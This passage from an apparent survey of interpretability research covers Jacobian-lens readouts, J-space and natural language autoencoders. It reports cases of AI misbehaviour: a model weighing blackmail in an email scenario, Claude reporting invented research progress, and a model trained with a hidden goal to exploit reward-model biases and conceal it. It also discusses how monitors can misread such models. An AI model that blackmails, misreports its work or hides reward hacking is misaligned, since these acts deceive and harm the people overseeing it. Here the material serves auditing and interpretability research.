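There is also a serious argument for the opposing view that a circle is just seven ordinary features packed closely together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied superposition in networks that store which words a text contains. Each word is a separate yes-or-no feature, but because some words tend to occur together, the stored features can form clusters and cycles like those in language models. A model could therefore arrange the days in a circle without representing a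 cyclic quantity. The seven clusters that Gupta and colleagues found fit this explanation well.

The character count is a better case for curves. Gurnee and colleagues say that the ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing, and that both can be accurate. But the head's comparison is simpler to describe as a turn of the curve than as a table of interactions between count features and width features. The curve also led to a successful prediction. After finding one head that turns it, the researchers inferred that there had to be others, since one head couldn't produce enough curvature in the output. So the curve is the more useful description here, even if nothing in the activations forces us to choose it.

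### Finding curves nobody has named

The method in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) needs activations paired with known values of a concept, so someone has to choose the concept first. Bhalla and colleagues tried to avoid this by looking at which autoencoder features are active together. Features that cover different parts of a curve may have dissimilar directions, so grouping features by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues did, can fail to put them together. But such features may also be active together unusually rarely, which is a hint that they belong to the same curve.

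They used a model from physics, the Ising model, which gives each pattern of active and inactive features a probability proportional to

exp(sum over pairs of *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + sum over features of *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, *h*ᵢ accounts for how common the feature is, and *J*ᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features promote or exclude each other, given the other features. A strongly positive or negative *J*ᵢⱼ suggests that the two features belong to the same curve.

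In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also recovered a curve the researchers hadn't known about, for the amount of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once blur the groups. A person still has to look at each group and work out what changes along the curve.

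## The Jacobian lens and what single words capture

The methods so far find a direction or a curve first and then look for its name. Researchers can also start with the words and word pieces in a language model's vocabulary and, for each one, look for the direction in an activation that makes the model more likely to produce it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. They were mainly interested in parallels with a theory of human consciousness, but their experiments also measure how much of an activation single words can match.

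### From a word to a direction

Suppose we add a tiny amount to one number in the residual stream at some layer, let the rest of the network run, and see how much each number in the final residual stream changes. If adding 0.01 to the fifth number raises the ninth number of the final stream by 0.02, the derivative of the ninth with respect to the fifth is 2. A Jacobian matrix is a table of these derivatives, with a column for each number we can change and a row for each number in the final stream.

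The derivatives differ from text to text, because later layers respond to the same change differently in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues therefore take an average for each layer:

J = average over prompts, t and t′ of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at that layer and token position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. Later positions matter because an activation can influence words the model writes much later. The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, taken from text similar to the model's training data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the researchers usually left out the last layer because including it sometimes made the results noisier.

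Averaging keeps the effects that are similar across contexts. A derivative of 0.5 in every prompt averages to 0.5, while one that is 3 in half the prompts and −3 in the other half averages to 0. Information about spiders raises the score of *eight* when the text asks about legs, but its more consistent effect across contexts is to make the model more likely to write *spider* at some point.

The last step is to multiply J by the unembedding matrix. Each row of the product is a direction in the residual stream at the chosen layer that corresponds to one token. To read an activation, one multiplies it by J, applies the model's final normalisation, multiplies by the unembedding matrix and sorts the scores. When Sonnet 4.5 processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", *spider* ranks high in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

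### Comparison with two older lenses

The logit lens is the same calculation without J. The tuned lens corrects for the remaining layers, but it uses regression instead of J. For each layer, it fits the linear map that best predicts the model's final output.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on a question whose answer was *red* and whose unspoken intermediate step was *Mars*. The Jacobian lens gave *color*, then *Mars*, then *red* at successive layers. The logit lens gave fragments such as *vah* until more than halfway through the network, then *Mars* and *red*. The tuned lens gave *red* from about 38% of the way through and never ranked *Mars* first.

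Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained why a derivative stays closer than regression to what an activation contains now. Regression picks up whatever usually accompanies the activation, including the results of calculations the model has yet to do. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off those calculations. His response, which Anthropic invited, appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

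The Jacobian lens found the intermediate word most reliably on all six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst overall, yet it predicts the model's next token better than the other two at every depth. The Jacobian lens predicts the next token worst through most of the network. As with topic models, choosing a method by how well it predicts would mean choosing the least informative one.

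*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer published on Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, *spider* appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. In the Jacobian lens, *spiders* appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24. This result comes from a single prompt, but it agrees with the results for Claude.

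In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or whether a single average is too crude an approximation of so many later layers. In the last few layers, the list mostly gives the next token, which the model's output would show anyway. The lens is therefore most useful between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network.

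### Why the top words are not the best description

A ranked list scores each word separately. Measuring how much of an activation the words match requires adding several word directions together and comparing the sum with the activation. As with the long lists that sparse autoencoders produce, many combinations can rebuild the same activation, and most would use far too many words to read.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of words, usually to at most 25, and give each a non-negative weight. They call the set of all vectors built this way the J-space. It isn't a linear subspace, because the sum of two vectors in it may need 50 words. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest vector in this set, and the remainder is the activation minus that vector.

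A small example shows why the words in this sum can differ from those at the top of the ranking. Suppose the direction for *spider* is (1, 0, 0), for *spiders* (0.8, 0.6, 0) and for *legs* (0, 0, 1), and the activation is (3, 0, 2). Its dot products with the three directions are 3, 2.4 and 2, so *spider* and *spiders* rank first and second. But the best combination of two words is three times *spider* plus twice *legs*, which rebuilds the activation exactly. *Spiders* ranks second only because its direction is similar to that of *spider*, and its weight in the sum is 0.

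The researchers use gradient pursuit, an algorithm that adds one word at a time and always picks the one that best matches what is still unexplained. Here it picks *spider* first, which leaves (0, 0, 2). *Spiders* scores 0 on that remainder and *legs* scores 2.

The limit of 25 comes from a comparison with chance. The researchers kept adding words as long as each one improved the match more than a direction from an equally large random set would. In the middle layers, they typically stopped at about 25 words. Some of these words are closely related, so they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. For example, after the model had read only *shark*, the readout already contained *whale*, *fish*, *swimming*, *submarine* and *ocean*.

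When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the lens's top 25 across the middle layers combined, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words came from one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only a few, including many it hadn't reached yet. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggested in their commentary that several words often describe facets of a single object or scene. So *submarine* in the readout is reasonable evidence that the text relates to the sea, but poor evidence that it is about submarines specifically.

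### How much of a vector the words match

After subtracting the share that random directions would account for, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations in the middle layers that Gurnee and colleagues measured. The subtraction matters because the best few directions from a very long list will match almost any vector a little. For example, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would account for about 6% of a random vector.

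The researchers also measured the vectors for particular concepts. They prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the name of a concept, took the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 words accounted for a median of only 6–7% of such a vector. That is close to the chance figure in the example, though that figure would be lower in a larger space. A match of this size is therefore weak evidence that the word directions are special. Experiments that change those directions provide better evidence.

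The vector (2, 7.5) illustrates this share. Its first number is the amount of the word part, and its second is the amount of the remainder, which is at right angles to the word part. The squared length is 4 + 56.25 = 60.25, of which the word part contributes 6.6%. The cosine between the whole vector and its word part is the square root of this share, as it is in general. Here it is 2/7.76, or 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. A vector rebuilt from the words and their weights would therefore point in a very different direction from the original. By the test of recovery, this is a poor translation, and descriptions in whole sentences recover far more of the variance.

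Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the J-space as less than a tenth of the overall activity in Claude's internal processing. *J-Space* notes that this figure is neither a share of the dimensions nor a direct measure of information. Together, the word directions can span the entire residual stream, and the J-space is small only because of the limit on how many can be used at once.

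### Swapping words inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", *Soccer* was high in the readout. They then swapped the amounts of the *Soccer* and *Rugby* directions in the activations. If an activation contains 3 of *Soccer* and 0.5 of *Rugby*, the swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves everything at right angles to both directions unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

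They repeated this with concept vectors split into a word part and a remainder, scaling every change to the same size. The new item always started outside the model's ten most probable answers, and a swap counted as a success if the new item reached the top five.

A second experiment used 90 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. To get a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, the researchers averaged activations from other prompts that implied it. The word part, now built from 25 words, typically accounted for 10–15% of this vector's variance. Here a swap counted as a success only if the model's top answer changed to the one the new concept implied.

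| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| Word part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

A small share of the variance can have this much influence because later parts of the network take dot products with particular directions. A component that reads along the first axis gets 2 from the vector (2, 7.5). Changing the 2 to −2 flips the sign of its input, while changing the 7.5 has no effect on it. The share of variance counts all directions equally, but the network doesn't. The smallest singular values of a weight matrix can matter for a similar reason.

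The first experiment is less surprising than it looks from the percentages. The researchers chose the word directions for their average effect on which words the model produces, so swapping those directions should change the word produced. Scaling the changes to the same size also favours the word part, because the remainder in the example is naturally 3.75 times as long. The 59% and 5% therefore compare how effective the two directions are at equal strength, not how much each contributes in ordinary use.

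The two-step questions are a harder test because the swapped word is not the answer. Replacing *spider* with *ant* changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the effect doesn't simply come from the *ant* direction containing a little of *6*. Swapping the remainder succeeded in 28% of these trials. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the word directions fixed, so it seems to depend on later layers turning the remainder back into word directions.

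The swaps also worked much better for some concepts than for others. Replacing *France* with *China* gave the right new capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words succeeded in none of 48. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that it represents them along directions that don't match the number words. The circles that Llama uses for addition would fit the second explanation.

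### Properties used but not named

The model can use a property without the property's name appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word should be an adjective, preceded by one of two questions. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", an adjective, but neither *adjective* nor *adj* was among the readout's top ten words at any point in the passage. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, it answered "adjective", and words meaning "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the passage.

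The same pattern held for verb tense. *Past* never appeared when the model only had to continue a passage in the past tense, but it did when the model was asked when the events took place. The model also continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect appeared at few or no positions unless the model was asked for it. The text was identical in each comparison, so only the question can explain the difference.

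The character count of a line, which the earlier study found stored along a curve, behaves in the same way. When the model had to continue a passage and break the lines at the right width, the readout contained no numbers, and a swap that replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So a word's absence from the readout isn't evidence that the model lacks the information or isn't using it.

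The presence of a word doesn't show that the model is using it either. When the model read a Spanish passage, *Spanish* appeared in the readout whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Replacing *Spanish* with *French* changed the language the model named and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

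A word can even be false of the text. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python, *python* rose in the readout. Their measure of the coding language along a direction with the word part removed hardly changed. By contrast, a real past-tense sentence shifted the corresponding measure of tense by six standard deviations, while *past* stayed far down the list. *Python* correctly describes what the model was told to imagine, but it is wrong as a description of the code.

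### Tests on open models

The percentages above are for one of Anthropic's models, but other researchers can apply the lens to models with public weights. Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a form the lens can partly read, but he is not persuaded of all the finer claims about the J-space. On some of his two-step prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which gives some support to the suspicion that the two overlap. He expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

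In one example of this use, Claude Opus 4.5 had ignored some fabricated search results and reported invented research progress instead, without explaining why. The readout at a position inside the search results included *fake*, *injection* and *fraud*, which suggested that the model had treated the results as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda said he wouldn't have thought of this explanation on first reading.

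Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested the lens on several open models using passages in a language that the prompt never names. Some tasks required the model to work out the language and look it up in a table, while a control question didn't need the language. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the language's name ranked higher when the task needed it, although the model answered 94% of both kinds of question correctly. A single linear formula could identify the language from the activations in every condition. Its accuracy was about 58% for the control question and 81% when the question asked for the language, compared with at most 9% with shuffled labels. This supports the finding that a property can be present without its name ranking high.

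Mazaheri also compared a word's rank in the lens with its weight in the sum of word directions. The rank correlation was only 0.24, and the weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. The example of *spider* and *spiders* shows how a word can rank high and still have no weight. The correlation overstates the disagreement, because with so many weights tied at zero, even perfect agreement couldn't give a correlation above about 0.5. Still, a high rank isn't good evidence that a word belongs to the J-space part of an activation, so the figures for the J-space don't automatically apply to the words in a published ranking.

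Rank is also a poor measure of how much a word matters. Mazaheri found three components of Qwen that changed the rank score by amounts within 12% of one another, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

Another of Mazaheri's objections resembles the problem of rescaling film factors. One can multiply the residual stream at any layer by a positive number and adjust the network so that it still computes the same function. If the stream at one layer doubles while the final stream stays the same, a given change in the final stream requires twice the change at that layer, so every derivative in J halves. Comparing the sizes of the matrices to find which layers affect the output most could therefore give different results for two networks that behave identically.

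The readout doesn't change, because half of J multiplied by twice the activation gives the same vector. The shares of variance and the cosines within a layer don't change either, so this objection doesn't affect the measurements by Gurnee and colleagues. Stretching only one axis would change the cosines, as it does in film models. But it would generally also change what a transformer computes, because the normalisation before each part of a layer depends on the length of the whole vector.

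### Concepts longer than one token

A more practical limitation is that each direction corresponds to a single token. When Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it material for blackmail, the lens could show blackmail only as the fragment *black*. Similarly, the best match for photosynthesis was *phot*. A reader who already suspects the answer can complete such fragments, but *black* could also be the start of *blackboard* or the name of a colour.

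Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that stop just before the word, then averaged the activations at the stopping points. After correcting for general variation in activations, this gives a direction for each whole word, however many tokens it has. On 126 two-step questions, the Jacobian lens found far fewer intermediate concepts as their names grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at all lengths. Replacing the direction for *Tchaikovsky* with the one for *Beethoven* in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the answer from Russian to German. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

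Even a list of complete words doesn't show how they are related. *Spider*, *legs* and *eight* might mean that spiders have eight legs or that the model is counting eight spiders. In another extension, the oracle lens, the researchers trained a language model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to as much of an activation as possible. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance. This can't be compared with the 10% for single words, because the researchers first rescaled the activations to vary equally in all directions. But on the emails, the phrases included "expose his affair and", which, unlike *black*, specifies what the model might do and to whom.

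## Natural language autoencoders and whole-sentence descriptions

A reader given a list of phrases such as "expose his affair and" still has to work out how they fit together. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in several sentences, and tests the description by rebuilding the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev (2026) independently developed a very similar method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

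### From a vector to text and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both made from the model whose activations it describes. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation without access to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes English as replacing the list of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, so there are no directions to label afterwards.

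The verbaliser's prompt asks it to explain a vector and contains a placeholder token. The activation, multiplied by a fixed number, replaces that token's embedding, and the verbaliser then writes a few short passages. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

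Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. If both have length 1, this error equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so a cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 0.2. Suppose the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.6. The share of variance explained is then 1 − 0.2/0.6, or 0.67.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbaliser has to learn by reinforcement learning instead, because picking a word is an all-or-nothing choice with no derivative. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the program scores each by how accurately the reconstructor recovers the activation from it, not by whether the description is true. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, training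 makes the third more likely and the first less likely. A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from moving far from its original way of writing.

The finished NLAs explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance. The share grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same amount. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the share from 0.38 to 0.71. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every position in a text of more than about 10,000 tokens.

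### The warm start

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation from a later layer in place of an embedding, because it has never received such an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next, with the last feature describing the end of the text. The verbaliser then learns to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training alone, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

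Claude is given only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what another model might represent. These summaries also determine how the finished descriptions read. In early experiments without the warm start, some NLAs ended up producing garbled text even though their reconstructions improved. The descriptions are therefore readable largely because of the warm start and the penalty on drifting from it, not because of the reconstruction score.

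### Activation oracles

The main alternative is an activation oracle, a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Its training is supervised, so researchers need examples with known answers. They can get these by, for example, instructing a model to talk about quantum mechanics and then asking the oracle about activations from that conversation.

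An oracle is more convenient for someone who knows what to ask, but the question also makes the answer easier to guess. If a researcher asks whether a model has inferred that its user is Russian, a "yes" may come from the question rather than the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by as much as 10% in either direction. In one test, an oracle explained a reference to bypassing electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names.

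*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made things up when pressed for specifics. Many apparent successes had a simpler explanation, which the paper calls text inversion: the oracle recovered some of the words near the activation and paraphrased them, so its answer contained little that a reader couldn't have worked out from the text. The same objection applies to NLAs, but they at least produce their descriptions without being prompted by a question.

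### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model normally ended the second line with *rabbit*. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times. It also quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt.

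To test whether the rabbit mattered, the researchers changed *rabbit* to *mouse*, *habit* to *house* and *carrots* to *cheese* in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common endings were *mouse* and *house*. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

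Because the edited text contained the word *mouse*, the added vector might simply have made the model more likely to write *mouse* anywhere. To avoid this problem, another experiment told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the instruction and again added the difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. The edit contained no numbers, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses. However, the original behaviour depends on the size of the promised reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

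### Leads for an investigation

Even a partly wrong description can help researchers decide where to look. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word *vodka* appeared in the prompt, and the answer was still in Russian when the researchers replaced *vodka* with *champagne*. They then suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. These examples confirm the diagnosis whether or not everything in the descriptions was true.

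The most ambitious test was an audit of a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Its training texts included invented documents about an Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

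Agents with an NLA managed this without seeing any of the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder did not reliably do better than agents without one. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but the agents found none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had trained both tools on general text that didn't include the invented documents.

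The comparison is still not quite equal, because the NLA started as a copy of the audited model and so had already learned from those documents. A description that named the Oxford paper could have come partly from what the verbaliser had learned in training. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the audited model had learned the same thing, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what that particular activation contained. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not the concept behind them. When agents could search only the early training texts, which included the invented documents, they often found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no advantage. When they could search all the training data, they looked mostly at the later material, and the NLA did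 raise their success rate.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether NLAs can describe vectors that no text produced. They repeated the word analogies from embedding research with activations from four open models. For *king* − *man* + *woman*, a successful description would contain *queen*. With activations taken at the words themselves, 80–87% of descriptions named the target word. The added words appeared less often, and the subtracted word almost never did. In the usual test with word embeddings, by contrast, the nearest word was almost always one of the inputs.

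Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted only analogies for which the third word's activation alone never produced the target. For these, the composed vector still produced the target in 77–82% of descriptions. This rules out simple association with the third word, but the verbaliser might still detect the combined words and complete the analogy itself. They also described the difference between a model's activations and those of a version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned models.

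### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to pick out the claims in the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions that a reader could check against the text, and to judge whether the text supported them. According to figures quoted in a later study of the method's robustness, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named entities such as people and places, and 24% of claims about specific details. So a reader can usually trust the general subject, but most of the details are confabulated, meaning that they're fluent but not true of what they describe.

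The false details tend to fit the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a real collection of royal annals that the text didn't mention. In Chalnev's system, a story about Alice giving apples to Bob became one about Sarah giving away marbles. The activation apparently indicated that a female character was giving away countable objects, and the verbaliser supplied a typical name and object.

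An activation may contain information even when its description is vague or wrong. Chalnev compared simple linear formulas, fitted to the activations, with a language model that read only the descriptions. He tested both on the same yes-or-no questions about the text, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Question | Linear formula on the activation | Reading the description |
|---|---|---|
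| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Sport or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The last result is partly due to the training data, which was all in English. Adding other languages raised it to 78.5%. Arithmetic was harder to fix. On multiplications with two-digit answers, the descriptions never contained the exact answer and contained its first digit only 52% of the time, while a linear formula recovered that digit every time. A formula is probably better for someone who already knows which property they want to measure, and the description is more useful for someone who doesn't.

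### Starting from false descriptions

Since Claude's guesses supply the original wording, researchers tested what would happen if the guesses were false. They trained two NLAs on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, one with Claude's normal summaries and one with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in fourteenth-century Portugal. The researchers then had another Claude model score the truth of each claim in the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

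| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counts as "plausible" here if it is true of the text, because nobody can directly check whether it is true of the model's processing. The NLA with the false start learned to reconstruct the activations almost as well as the normal NLA, but still made almost no true claims. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA's claims less accurate while improving its reconstructions.

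The researchers offered two explanations, and both may be right. The first is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last paragraph of an NLA's description, which deals with that word, matters far more to the reconstruction than the rest. An NLA trained on last paragraphs alone reached 0.67. The second is that the false claims vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor can learn. If texts about weaving regularly lead to claims about Portuguese villages, "Portuguese villages" can serve as a code for weaving. The swapped labels for *car*, *truck* and *flower* worked the same way.

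Training removes some kinds of bad text. In another experiment, the researchers added to every summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared from all the descriptions in fewer than 100 of roughly 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes wastes space because it doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, but one that changes with the activation can be very helpful even if it is false.

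These figures come from a fairly small, dated model and a fifth of the texts that Anthropic used for the same model. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims, although it explained less of the variance (about 0.61). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it also beat their NLAs for the two Haiku models on four of five tests of useful content, despite its lower reconstruction score. They caution that the models differ in other ways, but both comparisons show that explaining more of the variance doesn't reliably mean a truer description.

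### Why sentences recover more than single words

NLAs explain 60–80% of the variance, while the single words of the Jacobian lens accounted for less than 10%. These percentages are not directly comparable because they measure quite different things.

| | Single words | NLA descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Code | usually at most 25 words, each with a weight | up to about 500 tokens of connected text |
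| Decoder | adds up fixed directions | a trained language model |
| Meaning of a score of 0 | no better than random directions | no better than the average activation |
| Share of variance | less than 10% | 60–80% |

The decoder probably makes a large difference. In the earlier example, the vector (2, 7.5) has a word part of 2 and a remainder of 7.5. Adding up word directions can rebuild only (2, 0), which accounts for 6.6% of the squared length. A trained reconstructor may have learned that activations with this word part usually have a remainder of about 7. It could then produce (2, 7) from the same words, leaving a squared error of 0.25 out of 60.25. The words would now account for more than 99% of the squared length, although they contain no more information than before. The improvement comes from what the reconstructor has learned about typical activations.

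The longer text also helps, because it can describe the order of events, the style of the passage and its last few words. The figures also come from different models and layers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 first. The difference between the two percentages therefore doesn't measure how much of a thought takes a whole sentence to express. A fairer comparison would train a reconstructor on the word lists and measure both methods against the same baseline.

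Neither percentage measures whether a description is true. The single-word score at least uses fixed directions, each with a known average effect on the model's output. In an NLA, the verbaliser and reconstructor can end up using any code that allows good reconstruction, and the false start shows that such a code can look like ordinary English.

### Identifying a vector and describing it truly

A description can be specific enough to pick out one activation from many and still be wrong about it. Someone could find a friend's suitcase at an airport from the description "the red one with a broken wheel" even if the wheel is fine, as long as no other suitcase is red. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but he took this mainly as a check that the two models worked together, not as evidence that the descriptions were good.

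*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the two abilities separately on Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The method was to run a description through the reconstructor and measure the cosine between the result and the true activation. One test compared each of 40 descriptions with eight descriptions of activations from other conversations, and the right description had the higher cosine in all 320 comparisons.

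Another test compared each correct description with a copy in which one claim had been changed. For example, one description said that the user was interested in trademark compliance, and the altered copy said *copyright* instead. The original beat the altered copy in only 60.2% of comparisons, averaged over 35 conversations (95% interval 47% to 73%), where guessing would give 50%. The altered descriptions could still be matched to the correct activation among 40 candidates about 95% of the time, as often as the originals.

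One false claim adds little to the reconstruction error because it moves the reconstruction only slightly, in a direction almost perpendicular to the existing error. The reconstruction is typically about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one word moves it by about 1.6 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, which is accurate enough for angles this small, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06 degrees. This matches the average increase of 0.06 degrees that Denamganaï measured for rival descriptions with one false claim. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, because it changed more words. Using the description of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

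Training barely penalises the verbaliser for getting such differences wrong. It never requires the verbaliser to choose between two accounts of the same activation, so an explanation that says *copyright* scores almost the same as one that says *trademark*. But a one-word difference may be crucial to someone monitoring a model, as with "the model plans to report the error" and "the model plans to hide the error".

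A serious weakness of Denamganaï's test is that it assumes the NLA's original description is true, when it often isn't. If *trademark* was a confabulation, both versions are false, and even a perfect judge would have to guess. If only 24% of the original claims were true, as with details in the Opus 4.6 NLA, a perfect judge would get those 24% right and half of the remaining 76%, or 62% in total, which is very close to the actual 60.2%. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the reconstructor fails to recognise true claims or whether there were too few of them to recognise. Either possibility is a problem for someone reading the descriptions, who doesn't have the true activation to compare them with.

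The test also covers just one NLA, and it checks only claims about the conversation, which a monitor could verify by reading the conversation itself. An NLA would be more valuable for claims about what the model intends, but Denamganaï did not test those claims.

### Paraphrases and repeated claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two models had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. Each change lowered the share of variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï got similar results when a model outside the pair rewrote the descriptions. The median rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, although 5% of rewrites moved it by more than a quarter.

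The paraphrase tests are good evidence that the information isn't mainly in odd spellings or unusual word choices. But they can't rule out a code in which one meaning stands for another, because a false claim survives translation into French. If "Portuguese villages" stands for weaving, "villages portugais" may do so equally well.

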